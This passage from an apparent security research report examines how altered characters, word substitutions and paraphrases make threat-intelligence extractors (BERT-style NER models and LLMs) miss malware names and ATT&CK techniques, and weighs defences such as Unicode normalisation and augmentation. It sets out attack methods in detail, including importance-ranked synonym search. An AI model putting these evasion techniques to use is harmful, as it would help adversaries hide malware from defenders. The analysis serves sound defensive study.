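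Precision rose for AttacKG under both light and heavy substitution, and for LADDER under light substitution. Santagati's discussion attributes this improvement to TRAM and rcATT, but precision fell for both in his tables. He explains the improvement by saying that the extractors return fewer techniques and so make fewer mistakes. A rough calculation for AttacKG supports this. For every 100 true techniques, its original scores imply that it returned about 121 techniques, of which 24 were correct. Its scores after heavy substitution imply that it returned about 23, of which 8 or 9 were correct, so an analyst who saw only the extracted techniques would find them more accurate than before.

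Zero-width characters did far less damage. TRAM's scores did not change, and AttacKG's improved slightly. Both probably discard invisible characters before analysis, as the standard BERT tokeniser does. The small losses for LADDER and TTPHunter may have another cause. Their precision and recall were the same whether Santagati altered every fifth word or all of them, although five times as many invisible characters ought to do more harm. His code also replaces line breaks with single spaces, which could by itself cause an extractor to miss a few techniques if it uses line breaks to separate headings and sentences. Only rcATT shows a clear effect, with recall falling by more than half when every fifth word was altered and to zero when all were.

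The published attack success rates are hard to interpret. As noted earlier, they don't follow the formula in the thesis, and they only loosely match the loss of recall. For example, TTPHunter lost half its recall to light look-alikes, but the thesis gives a success rate of 0.379. Averaging may explain the mismatch. TRAM's original precision of 0.371 and recall of 0.370 should produce an F1 of about 0.37, but the thesis gives 0.342, so the scores are probably averages over individual reports. The fall in recall is easier to interpret, so it is used here.

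Santagati considers the altered reports readable, but he measured only what the extractors returned. Most readers would notice accented letters scattered through an English report, and some of the substitutes in the heavy version only resemble the original letters. The results therefore show the effect of altering about half of the letters, which is far more than a careful adversary would risk.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, gives a better idea of what a small number of altered characters can do. It substituted look-alike letters in AI-written texts, all of which a RoBERTa classifier had detected before the change. With about 15 altered characters per text, 13% escaped detection. With 60, 41% escaped, and further changes made no difference. Altered characters probably hurt a technique classifier more, because it has to choose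 among dozens of answers rather than two.

Santagati also retrained the extractors on corrupted data. TTPHunter's recall fell to between 0.058 and 0.100, but AttacKG's and TRAM's scores did not change at all, so the corrupted data may never have reached them.

### Why the gradient test corresponds to no text

One more of Santagati's attacks, the fast gradient sign method, comes from research on images. Its formula is

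x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each number in the input would increase the error. The attack moves every number a small step ε in that direction. In a photograph the numbers are pixel brightnesses, and a slightly changed brightness is still a valid value, so anyone can save the altered picture and send it.

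The attack has to change the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, because a letter can't be altered slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Suppose the vector for "logs" were (0.20, −0.50, 0.10) and the gradient had the signs +, − and +. With ε = 0.1, the attack would produce (0.30, −0.60, 0.20). This new vector almost certainly matches none of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and rounding it to the nearest one may give back "logs".

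A forum seller controls only the characters in a post, and the extractor converts them to vectors, so the seller cannot submit a vector that no token produces. Santagati's curves for ε from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore show how sensitive the models are to changes in their internal vectors, which an attacker could make only with access that no author of a post or report has. Gradients can still help an attacker choose between real words, but the attacker then has to test each candidate as text.

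### Large language models

LLMs have seen a lot of untidy text during training, and they cope with altered characters better than the older extractors. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested three kinds of change that alter how text splits into tokens, including the insertion of many characters that carry no information. It describes the models' robustness as "seemingly surprising" and examines the mechanisms behind it.

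LLMs still misread some look-alike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) altered exam questions so that students could read them but chatbots would misunderstand them. Most popular LLMs recognised many of the look-alike characters and restored the originals, but they failed on others, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers looked for characters that people could read and LLMs would misread, so their result is weak evidence of how common such characters are.

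In threat reports, a misread digit may do more harm than a misread letter. An LLM can guess a damaged word from the rest of its sentence, but nothing around an IP address such as 192.0.2.44 indicates what the last number should be. Neither study tested extraction from threat reports, so it is unclear how far their findings apply there.

### Normalisation

The obvious defense is to clean the text before extraction. Unicode defines several standard forms for this purpose, and the most thorough, NFKC, replaces many variant characters with their ordinary equivalents. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), these variants include letters in special fonts and widths, joined letters such as the single character "ﬁ", and superscript numbers. If an adversary wrote PaleHeron in the extra-wide letters that East Asian computers use, software that applied NFKC first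 would convert them to ordinary letters before extraction.

NFKC doesn't touch the Cyrillic letter, though. It unifies variants of one character, and Cyrillic and Latin letters are separate characters that happen to look alike. It also leaves the zero-width space where it is. Each change needs its own remedy:

| Change to PaleHeron | What undoes it |
|---|---|
| Extra-wide letters | NFKC |
| Cyrillic letter for a Latin one | A table of confusable characters |
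| Zero-width space | A filter for invisible characters |
| Accent on an e | Removal of accents |
| Two letters swapped | Approximate matching or spelling correction |

A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, removes differences in capitalization and most invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as user names, not for cleaning prose.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a table that assigns each look-alike character a representative. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to a developer's post, paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. To compare two strings, a program converts each into a "skeleton" by separating letters from their accents, deleting invisible characters, replacing each remaining character with its representative and putting any accents back in standard order. PaleHeron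 with a Cyrillic a and PaleHeron with a zero-width space both have the same skeleton as the original, so a search that compares skeletons finds all three.

Skeletons are unsuitable as input to an extractor, however, because the table turns the digit 1 into the lowercase letter l, so the address 192.0.2.44 would begin with a letter. The consortium says that programs should use the table to test whether strings are confusable, not to normalise them. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so a team that stores the skeletons of malware names has to recompute them after an update.

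A language model needs readable text, so a cleaning program has to be more selective. It can look for words that mix scripts, such as the altered PaleHeron, which has eight Latin letters and one Cyrillic. The program can then replace the Cyrillic letter with its Latin counterpart or flag the word for an analyst. This test misses words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as the consortium's example, "scope". It also catches harmless names, since company and product names sometimes mix scripts for effect.

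Santagati lists input cleaning among his countermeasures but gives no scores for it, so it is unknown how much of the damage in *VICTIM* it would repair. A filter would remove the zero-width characters. The confusable table would restore many Cyrillic substitutions, but perhaps not those that look less alike, because the consortium excluded pairs that always look different at common sizes. The accented letters of the light version would need separate treatment.

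Defenses against altered and invisible characters don't catch misspellings such as "PaelHeron", because every character is legitimate. Approximate matching can link it to PaleHeron, but risks merging two programs with similar names. Automatic spelling correction is riskier, since dictionaries don't contain the names of new malware. Neither method makes sense for hashes and addresses. A hash with one wrong digit is a different hash, and no program can tell which digit was meant.

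### The cost for multilingual text

Underground forums operate in many languages, and some of the invisible characters that a filter would remove are part of correct spelling. In a Persian example from W3C, the words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner. Deleting zero-width spaces from a Thai post removes word boundaries that help an extractor. In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Even English-language posts contain joiners, because many emoji consist of several smaller ones linked by joiners.

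Look-alike mapping can do similar damage. If a program replaced every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one, a Russian post would become a mixture of two alphabets, and a model trained on Russian would do worse on the cleaned text than on the original. The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple search for strings with a look-alike in another script will flag large numbers of legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. NFKC can also corrupt numbers. It turns "8½" into "81/2", and it would add a digit to a malware version number followed by a superscript footnote number.

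Most of these conflicts disappear if the program considers context. The Unicode Consortium specifies where joiners are legitimate, such as between connected letters in Persian. A zero-width space between two Latin letters in an English sentence serves no such purpose, so a program can delete it with little risk. An invisible character in a report doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it, because publishers insert soft hyphens to mark where a long word may break.

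The cleaned text should be a copy kept alongside the original, because an odd character can be evidence. Suppose criminals register a domain that looks like example.com but contains a Cyrillic a, and a legitimate report prints it exactly. A program that replaced the Cyrillic a with a Latin one would put the genuine example.com on the blocklist and leave the criminals' site reachable.

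## Word substitutions that mislead entity recognition

Cleaning up characters doesn't help against an adversary who changes whole words. Suppose the adversary changes "Opening the invoice installed PaleHeron" to "Opening the invoice introduced PaleHeron". "Introduced" is a dictionary word written in ordinary letters, so a Unicode filter has nothing to correct. But an NER model may fail to label PaleHeron as malware, because "introduced" is weaker evidence of malware than "installed".

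Researchers ran the basic experiments on word substitutions between 2021 and 2023, using models of BERT's generation. They changed the name itself, the words around it, or its boundary (the first or last word of the name).

### How the search works

An adversary could try replacements at random, but it is quicker to find out first which words the model's answer depends on. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, deleted each word in turn and recorded how far the model's score for the correct label fell. For a word w in a sentence X, where the name's correct label is Y, the importance of w is

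I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

F_Y is the raw score for label Y, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If the deletion makes the model output a wrong label Z, the program also adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X).

Take "Opening the invoice installed PaleHeron" and the token "Pale", with invented scores:

| Deleted word | Malware | Organisation | No name | Model's answer | Importance |
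|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Malware | |
| Opening | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Malware | 0.3 |
| invoice | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Malware | 0.8 |
| installed | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Organisation | 2.8 + 1.1 = 3.9 |

The program skips very common words such as "the". For a name with several tokens, it adds up the importance of w for each token.

"Installed" comes first in the ranking, so the program looks for replacements for it. Dirkson and colleagues took up to 50 of the nearest words from a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. A candidate had to be the same part of speech as the original, and the new sentence had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to the old one. The program then queried the model with each survivor:

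| Replacement for "installed" | Filters | Malware | Organisation | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removed | Fails, different meaning | | | |
| installation | Fails, a noun | | | |
| deployed | Passes | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| introduced | Passes | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

With "introduced", the probabilities are 0.38 for malware, 0.51 for organisation and 0.11 for no name, so the model now labels the token as part of an organisation. If no candidate had changed the label, the program would have kept the one that lowered the malware probability most and moved on to "invoice".

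Dirkson and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it doesn't use the model's weights, but it does use the model's raw scores and many queries. A 20-word sentence may need about 20 queries for the ranking and up to 50 more for each word the program then tries to replace. A forum seller, who sees none of these scores, would have to run the search on a substitute model.

The filters guard against edits that change the correct labels. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) give the example of changing "Wilson rackets" to "Wilson guidance", which turns Wilson from a company into a person. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, call this "label shift" and found it widespread in attacks adapted from sentence classification. One such attack replaced "Sydney" with "soccer"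 in "the 2000 Sydney Paralympics", and the missing place name counted as a success.

Relation extraction has the same problem. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) argues that earlier attacks dropped mentions of names or replaced names with ones of another type, so some of the relations the model was supposed to find no longer held.

### Replacing the name

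The simplest way to keep the labels valid is to replace a name with another of the same type. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) did this in *RockNER* for the test set of OntoNotes, a large collection of general text with hand-labelled names. They linked each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, looked up its detailed class and drew a replacement from the same class. For instance, "Bari" could replace "Beijing" because both are classed as big cities. Few of the new names overlapped with the training data. Among product names, the share of words that also occurred in training fell from 44% to 8%.

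They also made a version with altered context and one with both changes. The table gives F1 as a percentage for four of the six systems they tested:

| System | Original text | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

BLSTM-CRF, an older type of network, learned only from OntoNotes, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. This pre-training helped mainly with the new names. Even so, the best model's score fell from 92.4 to 58.5 when both names and context changed. Many of its new errors were names given the wrong type. RoBERTa-CRF mistyped 14.3% of names, up from 4.5%, and missed 10.8% completely, up from 7.1%. Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models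 against adversarial attacks*, has since revisited the comparison between transformer models such as BERT and the older statistical ones.

These names were unusually hard because Lin and colleagues kept only those that the tested systems got wrong when given each name alone, as a one-name sentence. The exception was people's names, which they built by combining first and last names at random. The 29-point drop therefore overstates the drop to expect for an average new name.

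Dirkson and colleagues took names that a BERT model had labelled correctly and tried up to 50 random names of the same type in place of each. They counted the attack as successful if the model mislabelled any of the replacements. It succeeded for 97.5% of names in news text, 89.5% in online discussions and more than 99% in two biomedical collections.

The 50 tries explain much of this. If a model had a 7% chance of mislabelling each replacement, independently of the others, at least one of the 50 would fool it in 1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97% of cases. An adversary who can choose any name will nearly always find one that works, even though the same model could handle most new names correctly.

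A forum seller can choose names freely, but someone who alters a copied report cannot, because a new name would change the report's meaning.

### Replacing the words around it

Changing the context and leaving the name alone is closer to what adversarial rewriting of a report would involve. In *RockNER*, such changes lowered the F1 of RoBERTa-CRF by only about 6%. Lin and colleagues replaced up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in each sentence with words that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th for the gap, which fit the grammar but are unexpected. From several altered versions they picked one that lowered the score of BLSTM-CRF, the weakest system, so the other systems were tested on sentences chosen to fool a different model.

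Dirkson and colleagues aimed at each model directly, with the ranking described above, and the damage was much greater. These are the shares of originally correct names that BERT then mislabelled:

| Text | Whole name wrong | Part of the name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News (CoNLL-2003) | 36.3% | 51.0% |
| Online discussions (W-NUT 2017) | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| Diseases (NCBI) | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Diseases and chemicals (BC5CDR) | 38.8% | 45.9% |

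More than three quarters of the successful attacks on the two general collections replaced only one word. The effective changes were mostly one or two words away from the name and often replaced verbs. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", worked well.

A partly wrong name can be worse than a missing one. In an example from Dirkson and colleagues, changing "bought" to "purchased" made the model extract only "China" from "Republic of China", Taiwan's official name. If an extractor similarly shortened PaleHeron to "Heron", the database would gain a malware family that doesn't exist, and a search for PaleHeron would miss that entry.

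Specialised training did not help. BioBERT, which continues BERT's training on biomedical text, was about as vulnerable as BERT. SciBERT, which was trained from scratch on scientific text with its own vocabulary, was more vulnerable. It got 26.4% and 45.0% of names completely wrong on the two biomedical collections. Dirkson and colleagues suspect that the specialised vocabulary is the cause, because it may handle everyday replacement words badly. A model trained from scratch on security text could have the same weakness, though their experiments included no security text.

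Some of the successful substitutions would not fool a careful reader. Dirkson and colleagues found that their word list listed "paddled" as a synonym for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet". In "to vie for top UN post", the program replaced "vie" with "existence", because *vie* is French for life. Four doctoral students with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of the altered sentences on a five-point scale, and their average ratings were 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than those for the originals. Nobody rated whether the sentences kept their meaning, so that judgement relies on the similarity score.

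Chen and colleagues attacked a BERT model on three datasets, comparing five ways to choose which words to replace: by grammatical role, by grammatical link to the entity name, by closeness to the name within a phrase, by a gradient calculation, or at random. With five words changed per sentence, F1 fell by 10% to 20%. The gradient method was among the most effective, as expected, but so was random choice.

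Dirkson and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they removed the importance ranking, the share of completely wrong names dropped from 37.3% to 9.5%. The most likely explanation is the number of changes. According to Yang and colleagues, an average OntoNotes test sentence that contains a name has 24 tokens, so five random changes affect about a fifth of it and will often include an important word. Choosing words at random also lowered the similarity to the original sentence more, which suggests that part of its success came from damaging the sentence.

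How much a substitution harms entity recognition also depends on how the attacker picks the new word. Chen and colleagues found that dictionary synonyms did limited harm. Words that a language model proposed to fit the sentence did far more, though they preserved slightly less of the meaning.

The two studies also disagree about online text. Chen and colleagues found their attacks less effective on W-NUT 2017, a collection of short, messy posts with unusual names, and argue that a model can't rely much on such poor context. The context attack tested by Dirkson and colleagues succeeded most often on that same collection. Dirkson and colleagues counted only names that the model had labelled correctly before the attack, while Chen and colleagues measured the drop in F1, which can't fall as far if the model does badly from the start. It is therefore hard to predict how much a few changed words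 would matter in forum posts, which are more like W-NUT than like news.

### Interfering with the boundary

Yang and colleagues added a word instead of replacing one, copying the first or last word of a name to another place in the sentence. In one example, the model correctly labelled "Paul Fischer" as a person, but it no longer recognised the name at all after they added an extra "Fischer" at the start of the sentence.

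The program tried every position except those within two words of an existing name, where the inserted word might form a new name with its neighbours. An attack succeeded if either of two things happened:

- The model's labels changed somewhere away from the inserted word.
- The model's label for the inserted word changed when the program hid the original name.

By this measure the attack worked on 57% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones, depending on the model and the collection.

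Most of the successes come from the second condition, which is doubtful. In Yang and colleagues' example, the model labels a stray "South" as a place when "South Korea" is also in the sentence, but not when "South Korea" is hidden. They see this as an unhealthy dependence between unrelated words. But a person might also take the stray "South" for a typo by someone writing about South Korea, so it isn't obvious that the model has made a mistake.

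The first condition is closer to what a security team would care about. On English OntoNotes, only 15% to 22% of names had a boundary word that could disturb labels elsewhere in the sentence, compared with 41% to 55% on W-NUT. Even these figures include changes that corrected an earlier error, because the program compared the new labels with the model's old labels, not the correct ones.

Yang and colleagues call the altered sentences natural because their similarity scores are above 97.9 out of 100. Adding one word to a sentence of 20 or more words can hardly lower such a score, however odd the word looks. An analyst would probably notice a stray "Heron" in a report, though perhaps not in a scraped forum page full of leftover menu text.

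Entity recognition models also have trouble locating entity boundaries in unaltered security text. *A Cybersecurity Entity Recognition Approach Based on Character Representation Learning*, which describes a model for a collection of threat reports called DNRTI, identifies boundary accuracy as a key factor limiting performance.

### Do models memorise names?

Lin and colleagues conclude from *RockNER* that NER models tend to memorise the names in their training data and make too little use of context. New names reduced RoBERTa-CRF's F1 by 31% and new context reduced it by only 6%, as one would expect if the model relied on memory. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by hiding either the outer or the inner words of names from a RoBERTa model and measuring how much the probability of the original label fell. Hiding an outer word of an English name lowered the probability by nearly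 50%, far more than hiding the inner words did. They infer that the model may have memorised how names begin and end.

The comparison in *RockNER* is uneven, however. Lin and colleagues replaced every name with one that the systems couldn't recognise in isolation, but they changed only a few context words per sentence and chose those to fool a different model. When Dirkson and colleagues chose context words to fool the model they were attacking, one replacement was often enough to change the label of an unchanged name. A model that relied only on memorised names would not have been affected by a change to the surrounding words.

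RoBERTa-CRF's score of 63.4 on new names also suggests that context helped a good deal. Most of those names were chosen because systems failed on them when they appeared outside a sentence, although the people's names were probably easier.

If memory were the whole explanation, models should also recognize names that were common in the training data more reliably than rare ones. Dirkson and colleagues found some support for this in three of their four collections, where the names that fooled BERT were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced. But common names occur more often in running text, so the original names were likely to be common. If the program drew replacements from a list that included each name once, they would be rarer on average whether or not they fooled the model. Comparing the replacements that fooled BERT with those that didn't would have shown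 whether rarity mattered.

*What's in a Name?* (2020) directly examined the effect of name frequency in other language tasks. In one task, a BERT model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, and replacing the company name in both sentences with another sometimes changed its answer. The number of times a company appeared in the task's training data did not predict how well the model did with its name. The model did better with "Goldman", which appeared in four sentence pairs, and "Facebook", which appeared in none, than with "Microsoft", which appeared in more than 30. The paper attributes this to biases from BERT's pre-training, where all these names would have been common.

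The same paper tested whether names that split into more tokens cause more errors and found no significant difference. A few names did split badly. "Tobey" became "To" and "bey", and the model may have confused the first piece with the preposition.

Names and context probably both matter, to different degrees in different sentences. Lin and colleagues compared the names that RoBERTa-CRF got wrong after the name change with those it got wrong after the context change. The number of names in both groups divided by the number in either was only 0.04. The model can recognize some names from its training even in a new context, and it can identify others from the rest of the sentence even when the name is changed.

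### What this means for malware names

Every new malware family has a name that was in no training set. Extractors therefore face the conditions that Lin and colleagues created with a database even when no adversary has altered the threat report, and they face them with the programs that defenders know least about.

Published scores tend to overstate how well extractors recognize unfamiliar names. Ranzinger (2026), in a TU Wien thesis comparing NER methods for threat intelligence, found that most of the publications he examined report inflated scores because the same names occur in both the training and the test data. Suppose 70% of the names in a test set also occur in training, and the extractor finds 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its overall recall is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85. On a report about new malware in which none of the names occurred in training, its recall would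 be 0.60.

Ranzinger found that general LLMs working from a prompt did worse than extractors built for security text, even though LLMs are trained on more names and more text of every kind. The LLMs also took up to 50 times as long and used over 100 times as much energy. Giving extractors the context of the whole document lowered their scores, though it might be expected to help with unfamiliar names. These results are for unaltered text, so they don't show how an LLM would respond to replaced words.

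*RockNER* found that changing the context did no more damage when the names were new than when they were familiar. RoBERTa-CRF lost 5.2 points with familiar names and 4.9 with new ones, while spaCy lost 5.5 and 3.8. These figures give little support to the plausible idea that models depend more on the surrounding words when a name is unknown, and so are more vulnerable to changes in those words. But the context changes were weak, and a targeted attack on sentences with new names might give a different result.

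Jiang, Liu and Cui study these attacks on security text in *Textual adversarial attacks in cybersecurity named entity recognition* (*Computers & Security*, 2025). The general studies used news, web text and biomedical writing. Names of malware appear in different kinds of sentences from names of diseases or cities, so the percentages from those studies may not hold for threat reports.

The general studies score names sentence by sentence, but a threat report usually mentions its main malware many times, and the record needs the name only once. This repetition helps the defender. If an altered report caused a model to miss each of five mentions with a probability of 0.4, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Real misses are not independent, because the same unfamiliar name appears each time. Still, an adversary would have to change the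 wording around nearly every mention to keep PaleHeron out of the record. A forum post that mentions the name only once lacks the protection of repetition. Once an analyst has added the name to a list, an exact search will find it regardless of the surrounding wording.

### Whether data augmentation repairs it

Data augmentation means creating additional training examples by altering existing ones. Lin and colleagues tried three simple kinds with RoBERTa-CRF. They swapped each name for another of the same type from the training data, replaced the letters of names with random letters, or joined the first half of one sentence to the second half of another at a name of the same type:

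| Additional training examples | Original text | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Swapped names | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| Random letters | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| Joined sentences | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Replacing names with random letters in the training data helped most. The model can't memorize a label for a name like "Xqvob", so it has to infer the label from the rest of the sentence. But this recovered only 2.9 of the 29 points lost when names were new, and 1.5 of the 33.9 points lost when both names and context changed. Joining sentences made the results worse, possibly because many of the joined sentences were ungrammatical.

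All three methods slightly lowered the score on text with new context. The differences may be chance, but they are plausible because a model that relies more on the surrounding words will do worse when somebody changes them. The methods are probably still worth using for threat reports, since new malware names are certain to appear and attacks on the context are so far only a possibility. Random letters may also prepare a model less well for names like PaleHeron, which consists of two ordinary words.

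Yang and colleagues tried a related remedy against their boundary attack, randomly hiding the first and last words of names during training. On English text, hiding half of these words lowered the attack's success rate from 73.2% to 67.7% and reduced F1 by 0.9 points. On Chinese text, the success rate hardly changed. Hiding 80% of the words lowered the Chinese rate to 71.5%, but F1 fell from 85.0 to 63.0.

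They also retrained the model on a mixture of original and attacked sentences, a form of adversarial training. The English model's F1 fell from 89.2 to 75.4, and the attack still succeeded 68.6% of the time. They write that retraining did not substantially damage F1, but this is true only of the Chinese model.

### Detecting the replaced words

A defender can also look for the replaced words before extraction. Since attacks often use rare synonyms, one established method replaces rare words with more common ones, which would turn "salubrious" back into "healthy". Another makes several copies of a text, replaces random words in each and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the wrong answer depended on one carefully chosen word, the model should answer correctly on most copies.

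*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested such methods on film and business reviews that attacks had altered so that a classifier would misjudge them as positive or negative. Voting with random synonyms restored the correct classification for 75.7% of the altered reviews. Voting with random words from the same subject area, whether or not they were synonyms, restored 83.7%, and a combination of methods restored 93.2%. A few random changes do little harm to a review because it usually contains many words that show whether its author was pleased. But the only evidence that PaleHeron is malware may be one verb, which a random replacement could easily remove.

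*RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a detector to find words that look like replacements, then hides them from the classifier. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about phishing. The classifier labeled the original as science and technology with a confidence of 0.97, but labeled the altered version as world news. With most of the altered words hidden, it returned to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96. The detector also marked an unaltered "chief", but hiding it made no difference to the topic.

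A detector of this kind can harm NER by hiding the wrong word. It looks for words that are improbable in their sentence, and a previously unseen malware name is extremely improbable. If the detector hid "PaleHeron" along with the suspicious verb, the defence would suppress the name more thoroughly than the attack did.

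## Paraphrased reports and missed attack techniques

Replacing a single word often leaves a trace, such as a rare synonym that a detector can look for, but rewriting the whole sentence may leave none. For example, an adversary can change "PaleHeron logs keystrokes" to "PaleHeron keeps a copy of everything staff type", which uses only common words. This is a cue-removing paraphrase, which describes the same behaviour without the words extractors use to recognise it. Jin and Shin call it "semantic poisoning". It mainly threatens the extracted list of ATT&CK techniques, since nobody can paraphrase a hash or an address.

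### The same behaviour without the usual words

| Technique | Usual wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| T1056.001, Keylogging | logs keystrokes | keeps a copy of everything staff type |
| T1547.001, Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder | adds a Registry run key for persistence | joins the programs that Windows opens when someone signs in |
| T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | exfiltrates data to its C2 server | sends the copy to the machine that gives it orders |

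"C2" stands for command and control, the connection through which attackers direct their malware. An analyst could assign the same three techniques to either version. A rule-based pipeline that looks for the verb "log" with the object "keystrokes" would miss the paraphrase, which contains neither word. A trained classifier may do better, but "keeps a copy of everything" also resembles sentences about backups or stolen files. An LLM's training data describes keyloggers in many ways, so it would probably recognise the sentence on its own. But in a full report, it has to find that sentence among a hundred others and then choose from hundreds of catalogue entries.

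Even on unaltered text, an extractor can choose the wrong technique when a report and the technique's definition use different words. *CTI2TTP* gives the example of malware that writes itself to the run key to survive a restart. The correct parent technique is T1547, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, whose name and definition share almost no words with that description. A model may instead choose a technique with more similar wording, as the extractor at the start of this report did when it returned T1112, Modify Registry. Removing cues usually makes an extractor's errors worse, but the paraphrase in the table might help here because it leaves out the word "Registry", which pointed to the wrong entry.

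### Ordinary reports already differ this much

Honest writers produce the same effect, because security companies differ in how closely they follow ATT&CK's wording. If one company wrote the table's middle column and another the right-hand column, an extractor trained on the first company's reports could miss all three techniques in the second's.

The training data can make this worse. TRAM2 labels whole sentences in its 151 reports, while AnnoCTR marks the exact words that support each label in its 117 reports. For *CTI2TTP*, three threat analysts re-examined 21 of the TRAM reports and found unlabeled sentences that clearly described a technique, typically by paraphrasing or implying it. In training, each of these sentences counts as an example of text without a technique, so a classifier may learn to ignore the kind of wording that an adversary would choose.

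In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) looked at which publishers' reports suit extractors best. They ran 29 extraction methods on 90 reports about three campaigns: the SolarWinds and XZ Utils compromises and the attacks on the Log4j software library. For SolarWinds, about 60% of the reports that contributed most of the correct techniques came from Google and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. These reports were also much longer than the rest and may describe more techniques, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

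Companies also give different accounts of the same attack and different names to the same malware. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity*, classifies the errors that LLMs made on a wide range of threat-intelligence tasks. For general-purpose models, conflicting reports contributed to 25.4% of errors, and differing names, such as PlugX and Korplug for one program, contributed to 5.7%. These shares overlap because one error can have several causes. LLMs did most of the sorting, and people reviewed only the cases where the LLMs disagreed or changed their answers. The resulting shares were close to those from human annotation, but individual errors may still have been misclassified.

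### Language models on full-length reports

Many early tests of LLMs as extractors used single sentences or short paragraphs. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) used 350 complete reports averaging 3,009 words. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to identify the attacking group, the start of the campaign, the software vulnerabilities exploited and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). Without examples in the prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities and 74% to 83% of the attack vectors, but between a third and a half of the attack vectors they returned were wrong.

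Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to other information in real reports, such as the same group's earlier campaigns or other groups that used the same method. In one report on the group APT37, one passage names links in deceptive emails as the attack vector, while another suggests the vector is unknown. Such contradictions occur without an adversary, and the study deliberately left adversaries out.

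They also ran each request ten times with the settings that should give the most repeatable output. The confidence intervals for average precision and recall were at most 0.03 wide, which is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. But two runs with the same recall can still miss different vulnerabilities, a difference that matters to a security team and that intervals for averages don't show.

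GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose probabilities were available, was poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model that gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 gets about 80 of them right. The gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the kind of information. A program that discards low-confidence answers will therefore discard some correct ones and keep some errors. Giving the model examples widened the gap for all four kinds of information, and fine-tuning widened it for all except vulnerabilities.

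Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also have trouble with long reports. Meng, Tang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.751 for GPT-5 on technique extraction, using benchmark questions they had converted into specific scenarios. When Jin and Shin gave the later GPT-5.5 complete reports, its F1 was 0.603 on AnnoCTR and 0.411 on TRAM2.

### How ARBITRA decides

Jin and Shin designed ARBITRA to read a whole report without accepting every technique that sounds plausible. It uses several LLMs, which they call experts, and separates proposing a technique from accepting it.

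The three experts are small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini) that Jin and Shin fine-tuned on labelled reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, first wrote a justification for every human label in the training data. Each expert learned a different way to justify a technique:

- One has to quote an exact phrase from the report.
- Another quotes a phrase and explains why a similar technique doesn't fit.
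- The third reconstructs the order of events in the attack and then assigns techniques to the steps.

Each expert reads the report and lists techniques. ARBITRA accepts a technique immediately if all three list it. If only one or two do, the program creates a claim that the technique is present in the report, with a starting score of 0.5. The experts generate arguments for and against the claim, and a fourth model, the orchestrator, sorts these arguments and gives each a strength between 0 and 1.

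An established formula called DF-QuAD combines the strengths. If the supporting arguments have strengths s₁, s₂, … and the opposing ones a₁, a₂, …, then

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A)

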